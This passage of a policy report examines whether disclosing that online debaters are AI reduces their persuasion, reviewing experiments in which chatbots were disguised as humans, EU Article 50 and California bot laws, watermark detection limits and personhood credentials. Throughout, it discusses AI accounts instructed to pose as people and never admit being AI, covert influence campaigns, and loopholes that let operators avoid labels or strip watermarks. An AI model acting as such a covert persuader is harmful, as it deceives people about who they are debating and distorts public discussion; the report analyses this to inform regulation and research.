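Disclosing a motive does not always help this much. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book. When a chatbot had instructions to steer them towards sponsored titles, 61.2% picked one, against 20% expected by chance. With an advance warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% still did. The difference was not significant, but its margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the notice may have had no effect or may have cut the rate by 12 points.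 Shoppers also had less reason to resist than someone defending a political opinion. They had come to pick a book, and the researchers had chosen the sponsored ones at random, so those were presumably no worse than the others.

### People who already knew

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% to 99% of participants in each group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. This includes the group that saw no notice, 29.5% of whom wrongly remembered seeing a label. The identity disclosure therefore gave almost no one new information. The experiment is good evidence about openly artificial chatbots, such as one on a party's website, but it provides very little evidence about what would happen if people learned that someone they had taken for a human was an AI.

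In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that an AI label made no significant difference to how persuasive written messages were. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure, so the label must have corrected many people's assumptions. The messages shifted opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed that by an estimated 0.1 points, with a margin of error below 2 points. But these readers did not converse with the AI, and the label called the author an "expert AI model", which may have sounded like a recommendation.

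Two experiments compared conversations with a supposed human and with a declared AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The researchers called it an AI to some participants and an "expert" to others, and beliefs weakened about equally in both groups. The "expert" label only partly hid the AI. In comments afterwards, 45% of that group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

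In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) disguised the AI more carefully. They introduced Claude Sonnet 4 as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, gave it a backstory, delayed its replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Participants' confidence in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed fell by about 13 points when they thought they were debating a person, and by 7 when they knew it was an AI. The replies had the same human-like style in both groups.

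That gap is probably too large, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human. About 180 remained in that group, so the exclusion removed roughly a third of it, and people who see through a disguise may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, the average fall for the whole group would have been:

(180 × 13 + 87 × 0) / 267 ≈ 8.8

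This is still more than 7, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

In Tomaino's experiments, people were persuaded less when they believed they were talking to a human, the opposite of what Ballot and colleagues found. A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 older experiments found that AI and human sources did not differ in their effect on attitudes, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* The effect of believing the source is human probably depends on the topic and on which human the AI pretends to be. Ballot and colleagues' participants rated the supposed person as more neutral than the AI, and this was linked to larger changes of mind. An AI posing as a man who opposes the wind farm in every post would not have that advantage.

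### The missing experiment

All of these studies compare people who held different beliefs about their partner from the start. The neighbour, however, learns that the electrician is an AI only after she has argued with him, perhaps liked him, and possibly moved towards his view. She could then reject everything he said, keep the facts but discard the stories, or still accept his good points. No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when they find out afterwards.

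A suitable one would recruit people who have agreed that a study may deceive them. Each would rate a policy, debate it on a forum with an AI posing as a local resident, and rate it again. The researchers would then divide them at random before a third rating:

| Group | What people learn before the third rating |
|---|---|
| Asked again | Nothing new |
| Identity | The resident was an AI |
| Intent | Someone had assigned the resident's side in advance |
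| Both | The resident was an AI and someone had assigned its side |

The group that learns nothing serves as the control, because opinions drift back after a conversation even when people are told nothing. Suppose the debate raised support by 10 points in both the control group and the identity group. If support then falls by 4 points in the identity group and by 1 in the control group, learning that the debater was an AI has undone 3 of the 10 points. Results from the intent group would show whether people object to the machine or to its fixed purpose, which a human propagandist can have too. To avoid Ballot and colleagues' problem, the analysis should include everyone, even those who realized they were debating an AI before being told.

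A test should have the AI argue from checkable facts in half the debates and from invented experience, such as lying awake because of a turbine, in the other half. Telling people that they are debating an AI would probably weaken the invented experience more, because it reveals that the events never happened. Research on images offers some support for this prediction. In the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images illustrated by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The comparison is relevant because a photograph, like testimony, is evidence only if the event took place. Most of the persuasion experiments used fact-based messages, and Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that labels may reduce an AI's persuasiveness more when it imitates human appeals.

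### Finding out afterwards

Ballot and colleagues told participants the truth at the end of their experiment but did not ask them to rate their belief again. The much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also don't show whether being told changes people's beliefs. The researchers avoided even asking participants whether they thought their partner was an AI, because most took part more than once and the question might have influenced later conversations. When the moderators of r/ChangeMyView exposed the Zurich accounts, nobody seems to have asked the people who had awarded them deltas whether they still held their new opinions.

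Two studies measured the effect of a late disclosure, though it concerned sponsorship rather than whether a supposed person was an AI. Salvi and colleagues asked participants to choose an e-book, then let them keep it or take a dollar instead. About a third kept the book. The researchers then told them which titles had been sponsored and let them choose again. In the groups where the chatbot had pushed those titles, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so most of those who had kept it still did. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels from the beginning, which suggests that surprise was not the main cause.

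The other study, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, used a writing assistant that suggested biased text as people wrote about a social issue. The writers' attitudes shifted towards the bias in the suggestions, and explaining the bias before or after the exercise did not reduce the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This may be a special case, because people who accept a suggestion put the argument in their own essay and may come to see it as theirs. Neither result gives much reason to expect that telling people afterwards would undo a covert bot's influence.

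### What a notice is for

Notices have other aims besides weakening persuasion, but almost all the evidence concerns that one. Disclosing an intent to persuade weakens persuasion far more than telling people something most of them already know.

A notice can also let people decide whether to take part. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their experiment can't measure this. Only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached one of the cards left before the chat began, but participants, unlike people in an ordinary online debate, had signed up for a paid study and had to complete at least two rounds to continue.

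If a label made one reader in five leave the conversation and had no effect on the rest, a shift of 13.1 points would become an average of 10.5 across all readers. Experiments that keep everyone in the conversation can't detect this, so they may underestimate the label's effect. Many of Tomaino's participants thought it was pointless to try to change an AI's position, and people who think that might well leave.

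A third aim is to protect trust in real people, and the evidence on it is indirect. Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb host profiles and presented some of them as AI-written. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Political forums now contain such a mixture. Reliable labels could remove some of the suspicion that real people face there, but nobody has tested whether that happens in a debate.

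The right to know does not depend on any measured effect. If the neighbour is entitled to know whether she is spending her evening debating a person, the operator wrongs her by hiding it, even if knowing would not change her opinion of the wind farm. A label can satisfy that right without reducing persuasion. Experiments can still show whether people understand the label. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that readers took "AI-generated" to mean that an AI had written the whole article without human supervision. That would be a serious misunderstanding in the electrician's case, because a human chose his side, and a label that only identifies him as an AI does not disclose this.

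### Posts without a label

When some posts carry a label, readers may draw conclusions about the posts that don't. Fact-checking researchers use the term "implied truth effect" for the finding that marking some false stories as false makes unmarked false stories more believable. AI labels may have a similar effect. In the survey in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people who saw labels on AI-generated images were more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with human-made images. It is unclear whether readers respond the same way to labels on accounts in a text debate, but it would not be unreasonable for them to do so.

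Suppose that 50 of a site's 1,000 accounts are bots. A labelling rule takes effect, the operators of 40 bots obey it, and the operators of the other 10 ignore it because they want their bots to pass as human. The chance that an unlabelled account is a bot then falls from 5% to:

10 / 960 ≈ 1%

Readers are right to trust unlabelled accounts more, and the ten covert bots benefit from that trust. The danger is greatest where those bots gather. If four of them join a wind farm thread with 16 residents, 20% of its unlabelled accounts are bots, but the neighbour, judging by the rest of the site, expects 1%.

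Explaining the labels may not solve this, because the implied truth effect persisted in fact-checking research even after participants learned how the labelling worked. Catching operators who break the rule would help more. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) uses signalling theory to argue that a label people attach to their own posts is only as reliable as its social enforcement, unless something else deters cheating.

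### When the AI is right

A notice that makes people resist a misleading AI can also make them resist a helpful one. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a model instructed to stay truthful defended the consensus among academic economists. Among people who firmly held a misconception, 34.4% reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning. The warnings also lowered trust in AI generally. If Ballot and colleagues' result holds up, an honest label also makes a chatbot less effective at correcting false beliefs, since the same chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by almost twice as much when it falsely claimed to be human.

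The loss is smaller in some other settings. Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label reduced ratings of headlines, including true and human-written ones, by 2.7 percentage points, while a "false" label reduced them by 9.3. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that Ji and Zhang found strong arguments partly made up for the lower persuasiveness of health corrections labelled as AI-written. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI, though they did not test it on a model that was correcting a mistake.

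Ideally, a warning would make people more discerning instead of more stubborn. Vicente and Matute (2026) found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that stressing how often an AI was wrong made people less likely to follow its incorrect suggestions in a medical task. But an argument over a wind farm usually has no right answer to check against, as medical advice does. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so a warning would probably make people doubt both.

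Honest operators can also lose trust by being open. *Unspectacular Feed* describes research in which detailed disclosures of how a news organisation used AI led readers to check sources more often but reduced their trust and their subscriptions, even though they had said they preferred detail. A health service that published its chatbot's instructions might face the same reaction as the campaign in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, while the electrician's operator avoids that reaction as long as nobody finds out.

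## What disclosure laws require and whom they miss

An operator who wants a bot to pass as a retired electrician has no reason to label it unless the law requires a label and someone enforces that law. California has banned some undisclosed bots since July 2019. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which is much broader, has applied since 2 August 2026. Neither law covers every way of running such an account.

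### The duties in Article 50

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it under their own authority. The regulation's text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 50*, gives them different duties. Three of these matter for an online debate:

| Duty | Who has it | Main exception |
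|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people who interact with it learn that it is an AI system | Provider | This is already obvious |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Provider | The system only helps with standard editing |
| Disclose that a published text on a matter of public interest is AI-generated | Deployer | A human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

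All three also have an exception for criminal investigations that the law authorises, so the police may sometimes run undeclared bots.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission reads these duties. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They interpret "obvious" narrowly, requiring that an average member of the likely audience have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. Knowing that chatbots exist is not enough. A coding assistant that only professional developers can use passes this test, but a bot posing as an electrician can't, because its operator has set it up to look human.

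One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. A line in the terms and conditions is not sufficient, nor is a vague word such as "assistant" or a mark that only software can read. The system must also say what it is whenever someone asks. The electrician's instruction never to admit to being an AI conflicts with this rule, and Siri's reply to Walsh that it would "neither confirm nor deny" being a computer would probably fail too.

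The guidelines list "AI bots on social networks and media" among the systems that must inform people. The law firm Ropes & Gray takes this to include bots in comment sections. The duty applies even if the bot starts the exchange, and a single reply counts as an interaction. But the system must be able to respond to people, so a bot that posts and never answers may be covered only by the separate duty on published text. This matters because most of the campaigns AI companies have exposed involved bulk posting. Simple scripts are not AI systems, so Article 50 would probably not apply to someone who used one to flood a public consultation with tick-box responses.

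The European Commission goes further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or handling correspondence. An agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If its provider can't tell in advance whether it will interact with people, the agent must identify itself wherever an interaction is reasonably likely. An agent that followed this rule would have to tell the neighbour that it was an AI working for, say, a rival energy company, which would be far more useful to her than knowing only that it was an AI. But Article 50 requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, so a court might not uphold the Commission's extra requirement.

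### Marks that software can read

The marking duty has applied to new systems since August. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Providers must also offer a means of detection, so a forum moderator should in principle be able to check a suspicious post.

Metadata disappears when someone pastes text into a comment box, so a lasting mark has to be in the wording. In one common method, a secret key divides the possible next pieces of text into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Software that has the key then counts the favoured pieces. In ordinary writing they make up about 50%. If a marked model chooses them 70% of the time, a text of n pieces exceeds the expected number by:

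(0.7 − 0.5) × n / √(n × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4 × √n standard deviations

That is 8 standard deviations for a 400-piece essay, which practically never happens by chance. For a 25-piece comment it is only 2, and about one in fifty human comments of that length would score as high by luck. Article 50 requires marks to be reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", so it probably offers little protection when comments are short.

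A mark also doesn't show who is behind a post. The provider need not mark the neighbour's post if she asks a chatbot only to correct her grammar, but if the chatbot changes the post's style, structure and meaning, the post should carry the same kind of mark as the electrician's, even though she is a real person with a real farm.

### Who is responsible for the electrician

Suppose an operator runs several forum accounts through a general-purpose model. Who has to tell the other users depends on what the operator bought.

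The operator may rent access to a bare model and write the software that reads threads and posts replies. In that case, the company that trained the model has supplied a model and not a system, and Article 50 does not explicitly apply to models. The operator has built the system and put it into service for its own use, which the guidelines give as an example of being a provider, so the operator must build in the notice. However, the definition of a provider refers to putting a system into service "under their own name or trademark", and a covert operator uses neither. It is hard to imagine a court excusing an operator because it hid its name, but the guidelines don't discuss the point.

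The operator may instead use a ready-made agent. The company that sells it is then the provider and must design it to identify itself, whoever uses it. According to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, this duty binds only providers. An operator who gets the agent to claim to be human has therefore not broken it, unless the operator changes the agent enough to become the provider of a new system. The guidelines give new training data as an example of such a change. It is unclear whether a system prompt containing a false life story would be enough.

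A person could also paste the replies in by hand. Under the guidelines, this is not direct interaction with an AI system, since another person passes on the output. The guidelines also prohibit using a human step to get around the rule, and they require disclosure of AI replies in a service that mixes human and AI replies, unless people have properly reviewed and sent them. Someone who pastes in replies without reading them has not met that condition, but the duty would still fall on the chatbot's provider, who can't see where the text ends up.

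The duty on published text may fill some of these gaps, because it binds the deployer, and an operator can be both provider and deployer. It covers only text that is open to a fairly large and indefinite number of readers, communicates knowledge, opinions or facts, and concerns a matter of public interest. Local matters count, as one of the guidelines' examples is an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, so posts about a wind farm on an open forum very likely qualify. The duty doesn't cover private messages, where a bot can learn the most about someone. The agent that impersonated an Iranian activist in chats with his contacts would therefore fall outside it even if its operators were in Europe.

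The exemption for human review is of little use to a covert operator. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts, so a quick skim or a spelling check is not enough. A person or organisation must also hold editorial responsibility, and the European Commission wants their identity and contact details to be easy to find. A newspaper can easily meet these conditions, but an operator posting as an invented electrician would have to reveal its identity to do so.

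Individuals have no duties as deployers when they act in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. An unpaid resident who hates turbines and uses a ready-made agent to post on the forum may therefore have no duty to disclose anything to the other users. If the same resident writes the software, they may count as a provider, and the exemption doesn't cover providers. The law is then stricter on residents who write their own agent than on those who use a ready-made one to deceive people in the same way, which seems hard to justify.

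Article 50 also doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university in the EU could probably repeat the Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView without violating Article 50, though data protection law and research ethics would still apply.

The forum has no duty under Article 50 if it merely hosts the posts. The guidelines only encourage it to preserve labels and marks. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, but that requirement does not cover a town forum.

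### Operators abroad and open models

Article 50 can apply to operators outside the EU. It covers providers if people use their system's output in the EU, unless that use is merely incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised. It covers deployers if they foresee that their output will spread there. An operator on another continent who joins a German debate about wind farms clearly foresees this. But a fine would be hard to collect from an anonymous operator with no office or money in Europe.

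Article 50 would now apply to the French advertising agency that filled fake local news sites with articles about Congo and Rwanda. Its subject was African politics, but the agency is a deployer inside the EU. The law would not cover the Chinese company behind comments on American data centres, because neither the company nor its intended readers are in Europe.

Free and open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50, but someone who releases only a component, such as a model's weights, is not subject to it. The European Commission only encourages such developers to help with marking. An operator who downloads a model and builds a bot around it therefore becomes the provider, with the duties to inform and to mark. Compliance then depends on the operator alone, who can leave out the watermark. The Iranian and Chinese campaigns that ran on freely downloadable models were in roughly this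 position, which suggests that Article 50 is weakest where companies can't intervene either.

### Small fines for small operators

The maximum fine depends on the size of the offender. With T as annual worldwide turnover, the limits for companies are:

large company: the higher of €15 million and 0.03 × T

small or medium-sized company: the lower of €15 million and 0.03 × T

A company with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €60 million, while a small agency with a turnover of €400,000 risks at most €12,000. The agency could treat that as a business expense if a client paid well for the campaign. Such a low limit is reasonable for a start-up that forgets to display a disclosure banner, but it is a weak deterrent to an agency that deceives people for a living.

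The neighbour, like anyone else, can complain to the authorities, but she would first have to suspect that the electrician is a bot. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office is responsible only in certain cases, such as when a chatbot's provider also made the underlying model. Ropes & Gray warn that national authorities may interpret the rules differently. A code of practice from June 2026 should help with marking and labelling, but it doesn't cover the duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI. Article 50 has applied for only four months, so it is too early to judge it by its enforcement.

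### California's bot law

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the user does this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, and aims to bring about a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

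An operator whose bot poses as a sleepless electrician before a referendum on the wind farm probably meets all three conditions. If the town council makes the decision instead, the law doesn't apply because there is no public vote to influence. An operator whose bot posted only accurate noise measurements could also argue that it had misled people about the bot's identity but not about the content. The Zurich accounts sold nothing and mostly weren't trying to influence an election, so they would probably have been legal in California.

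The definition of a bot is also open to argument. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the posts "are not the result of a person". ABTL (2019), an association of trial lawyers, pointed out that nobody has defined "substantially all". A customer-service account where an employee takes over after a few automated exchanges might not be a bot. An operator could also write some of the electrician's posts by hand so that the account might not count as one.

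The ban in the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2018) applies to bots "online", which means on any public-facing site or app. The law is better read as covering sites of any size, so a bot on a small town forum can break it. Commentators often attach a size threshold to the law; ABTL, for example, wrote that it covers only social media platforms with at least 10 million users. The code does define an "online platform" as a site or app with at least 10 million monthly visitors or users in the United States, but this threshold matters only in another section, which says that the law imposes no duty on service providers of online platforms.

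An earlier version of the bill would have required platforms to let users report deceptive bots, investigate the reports quickly and pass the results to the state's Attorney General (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2018). The final law contains none of these duties, so it depends on officials finding the bots themselves.

There seem to be no publicly known enforcement actions under the law, though private warnings or settlements may have gone unreported. The law firm Perkins Coie says the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and notes that it is hard to know whether someone online is in California. ABTL says people who have been deceived cannot themselves sue under the law, and it expected the state to spend little on enforcement.

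The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have removed most of these limits. It would have covered any bot that a reasonable person could take for a human, whatever its purpose. Such bots would have had to identify themselves at first contact and answer truthfully when asked, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. A committee held the bill back in August 2025.

California has since adopted two narrower laws, neither written for an AI that argues about politics on a forum. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes one that requires companion chatbots to carry a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake them for a human. The other, the state's AI Transparency Act, covers images, audio and video but not text, and took effect on the same day as Article 50. Mayer Brown (2025) reports penalties of $5,000 per violation,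 with each day counted as a separate violation.

### Rules elsewhere

At least six American states passed chatbot laws in 2025, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). Some address consumer deception in general, while others concern mental health, children or companionship.

State election laws are more relevant, but they mainly respond to faked recordings of candidates. By the end of 2025, 26 states had laws that prohibited deceptive AI-generated election content or required its disclosure (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*). Nearly all the disclosure laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. They might not cover a bot that makes accurate arguments under a false name, or one that starts posting a year before the vote. A federal proposal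 from October 2026 is also limited to altered or simulated video and audio of candidates.

China has required labels on AI-generated content, including text, since September 2025, and makes platforms partly responsible for checking for them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when a service relies on generative AI. Like Article 50, both countries' rules put most of the burden on companies that the authorities can identify.

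The EU's regulation on political advertising, by contrast, has required advertisements to name their sponsor since October 2025, whether or not an AI wrote them. If a developer paid an agency to run the electrician's account before a referendum, the posts might count as advertising, and the agency would then have to name the developer. The rule doesn't cover an unpaid enthusiast. An omission would also be hard to notice, because nobody expects a sponsor's name under a neighbour's comment.

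### What American campaigns disclose

The best recent evidence on disclosure comes from candidates who campaign under their own names. Gueorguieva and colleagues collected websites, X posts and emails from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates for American office between 2023 and 2025. Detection software flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated. Detectable AI content rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and the state legislatures.

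Disclosure was almost absent. One campaign website said that it contained AI-generated content, but not which parts. The researchers also examined 505 X posts with images that the software had flagged, and found no disclosure by the candidate or the platform.

The image detector was not very accurate, however. On 340 test images, half of them AI-generated, it wrongly flagged real ones in 5.2% of all cases, or about 10% of the 170 real images. At that rate, it would have flagged more campaign images than it did even if none were AI-generated, so its error rate on them must have been lower. Still, some of the 505 were probably ordinary photographs that needed no label. This problem leaves the finding fairly secure. When none of n cases shows a disclosure, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so even if only 100 of the images were AI-generated, the disclosure rate would probably be below 3%.

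This is evidence about voluntary disclosure more than about breaking the law, because most of the content was presumably not deceptive enough for a state law to cover. Still, if candidates with a reputation to lose hardly ever mention their use of AI, a covert operator is even less likely to volunteer it.

The state laws had no clear effect on how much AI content campaigns produced. Gueorguieva and colleagues scored each campaign's AI content from 0 to 1 and compared candidates in the same state before and after a law took effect, with other states as a reference. Across all offices, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Federal candidates under such laws produced slightly less AI content, but state and municipal candidates did not, and the researchers warn that the federal result doesn't show the laws caused the drop. A simpler comparison between candidates with and without such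 laws showed slightly more AI content where a law applied. These results are unsurprising because the laws don't cover most AI content.

Financial reports revealed little either. In the federal and state records the researchers could match, 129 candidates reported spending on AI tools. The detectors found no AI content from 48% of these candidates, probably because most of the tools were for outreach and logistics. A campaign that uses a free chatbot also has no spending to report. Gueorguieva and colleagues still recommend fuller reporting of AI spending and better labelling by platforms.

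### Operators who ignore the law

A common objection to disclosure rules is that the operators who do the most harm will disobey them. *AB 410 (Wilson)*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the failed 2025 bill, concedes that bad actors would probably not disclose their bots. It argues that labels on other bots would still teach people how common bots are and make them more watchful. That is possible, but labels may also make people trust unlabelled accounts more, which would help the remaining covert bots.

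Disclosure laws deter some operators more than others, because operators differ in how much they have to lose. A foreign intelligence service will ignore Article 50 of the EU AI Act. An advertising agency in Paris has an address, a bank account and other clients, so a rule against covert bots gives it a reason to turn down the work even if the fine would be small. The duty on providers also helps, because it makes commercial agents disclose by default that they are AI. An operator who wants an agent that hides this has to build one, which isn't difficult but does exclude casual users.

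A disclosure law also defines what counts as misconduct. When the Zurich accounts were revealed, the moderators could point to the forum's rules and Reddit could threaten legal action, but no general rule required an AI to identify itself. Under such a rule, an authority would need to prove only that the account was an undisclosed AI system and that a particular provider or deployer was responsible for it. It wouldn't have to prove that anyone changed their mind, which would be almost impossible.

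### Free and anonymous speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed requiring all bots in California to disclose that they are bots. It argued that the state has no significant interest in labelling bots that aren't malicious or deceptive, and that forcing them to identify themselves violates the First Amendment, the US constitution's free speech guarantee. A chatbot may deliver words that a person wrote in advance, and people also write the code of more advanced chatbots.

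The committee responded by citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that an AI has no more right to free speech than a toaster, but that restricting its output can violate people's rights. The question is then how closely the output expresses what a person wanted to say. In a 2024 Supreme Court case about content moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that technology may weaken that connection. Text that a model generates from patterns in its training data is further from its programmers' speech than a list of prepared answers.

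This reply is weaker for covert bots than for ordinary chatbots. The law professor Eugene Volokh and colleagues, whom the committee also quotes, point out that people who carefully shape a model's output to reflect their views may be speaking through it. The electrician's operator does this. The more precisely an operator controls what a bot argues, the stronger the operator's claim to be speaking, so a defence of disclosure can't rest on the idea that nobody is speaking.

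A labeling requirement can be defended on the ground that it demands little, since the operator may still say anything. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that American courts judge disclosure requirements less strictly than other limits on speech and routinely uphold them. It also thinks the public has a strong interest in knowing whether it is talking to a machine, and quotes a book by Harari in support. No court seems to have tested this reasoning on a political bot, so the outcome of such a case is uncertain.

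The effect on anonymity depends on what the label must contain. "This account is an AI" doesn't reveal who runs it, but the EU guidelines require agents to say on whose behalf they act. That could expose a dissident who has an AI argue in public because doing so in person is dangerous. A duty to investigate reported bots, as in the early Californian bill, would also put people at risk, because some users take their political opponents for bots, and a person who writes under a pseudonym may have no way to prove they are human without giving up their name. California avoided that risk by dropping the duty, but this left a law that hardly anyone can enforce.

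### Identity without purpose

Even if everyone complied with Article 50, the neighbour would know less than she needs to. The article requires a notice that she is talking to an AI system, but not disclosure of what the system has been instructed to achieve. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a notice modelled on the EU rule had almost no effect on persuasion, while disclosing the chatbot's instructions roughly halved it.

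This is a good objection to relying on Article 50 alone, but the article is still useful because a notice also lets people decide whether to take part. The Act also bans some manipulative AI practices, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which a few misleading posts about turbines would probably not do.

A general duty to disclose purpose would be difficult to write, because almost everyone who argues about politics has a purpose and requiring them all to declare it would be absurd. A workable rule would apply only where someone has instructed an AI system to defend a position, and would require the operator to disclose that position and who is behind it. EU rules already contain parts of this. Political advertisements must name their sponsor, and EU guidelines require agents to say for whom they act. But neither requirement makes the operator tell people that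 the system will keep defending its position whatever they say.

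## Proving that an account belongs to a person

Identification lets people prove that they are people, whereas disclosure laws require operators to label their bots. The neighbour's account would then have a proof that the electrician's account lacks. The neighbour could also use it to answer anyone who called her a bot, because the proof wouldn't depend on how she writes.

A personhood credential is a digital token that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Unlike a legal-name requirement, it would let people criticise an employer or a government anonymously. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how such tokens could work and what could go wrong with them.

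### How a credential works

The scheme requires an issuer, such as a government or a charity, to give each person at most one credential. It also requires that the holder can use the credential on many sites without the issuer or the sites being able to connect those uses, even if they pool their records.

Suppose the neighbour gets her credential from the tax office. Her phone generates a secret key, a very long random number, and computes a public key from it. The tax office checks her tax number, records that she has enrolled so that she can't enrol twice, and adds her public key to a list of valid keys. It never sees the secret key.

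When she joins the wind farm forum, her phone proves that she holds the secret key to one of the public keys on the list, without showing which one. It also computes a pseudonym for that forum:

pseudonym = H(secret key, name of the site)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. If she tries to open a second account, she gets the same pseudonym and the forum can refuse the account. On another site she gets a different pseudonym, and nobody without her secret key can tell that both belong to her. A banned user also can't come back under a new pseudonym.

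Cryptographers call the proof about the secret key a zero-knowledge proof. In a simple version, the secret key is a number s and the public key is P = gˢ, calculated in a number system where nobody knows a practical way to get from P back to s. To prove that she knows s, her phone picks a new random number r and sends the forum R = gʳ. The forum then tosses a coin and asks for one of two numbers:

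heads: r, which the forum checks using gʳ = R

tails: r + s, which it checks using gʳ⁺ˢ = R × P

Neither answer alone reveals s, because r is only a random number and r + s hides s behind it. But anyone who could answer both questions would know s, since subtracting one answer from the other gives it. An impostor can therefore prepare for only one of the two and has an even chance of facing the other. With a new r in each round, the chance that an impostor survives 40 rounds is:

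(1/2)⁴⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.1 trillion

Practical systems usually compress the rounds into a single message. They also prove a more complicated statement, namely that s fits one of the keys on the list and that the pseudonym came from the same s.

Adler and colleagues argue that AI can't obtain such credentials by itself because it can't pass as human in person and can't break well-designed cryptography. The second assumption holds only until a person or an AI finds a flaw in the scheme.

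Lost phones are a more ordinary problem. If she loses hers and the tax office has kept no record of which key she holds, it can't cancel the old key when she asks for a replacement, and she could end up with two. Adler and colleagues suggest letting all credentials expire quickly, which also limits the damage from theft. But a new secret key produces a new pseudonym, so unless the forum makes old verifications expire too, she could verify an extra account with every renewal.

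They also want several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out. This loosens the limit on accounts, because each person can open up to three on a forum that accepts three issuers.

### Ways to establish that someone is a person

The cryptography only protects a decision that the issuer has already made. How hard it is to get a second credential depends on how the issuer checks people:

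| Check | Getting a second identity | What the checker learns | Who has difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport chip or document shown in person | Hard | Legal identity | People without papers |
| Photo of a document and a face | Easier, since AI can fake both | Legal identity | People without papers |
| Iris scan | Hard with one's own eyes | A body measurement that can't be changed | People far from a scanner |
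| Vouching by members | Possible through separate social circles | Who knows whom | Newcomers and isolated people |
| Phone number | Cheap | A number that other sites also use | People without their own phone |
| Card payment | The fee, or a virtual card | Payment details | People with little money |

Identity documents are the obvious starting point because governments have already checked who their holders are. But Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep one.

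World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. According to the company's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs a person's eyes and face and turns the images into an iris code, which it uses to check that the person hasn't enrolled before. It then sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copies. The version of World ID released in April 2026 gives each service a one-time token so that sites can't tell which users they share, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*.

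Uptake has been slow. World had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update, and nearly 18 million by April 2026, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). Its target is one billion. At the rate of those 15 months, the rest would take:

(1,000 − 18) / 8 × 15 months ≈ 1,840 months, or about 150 years

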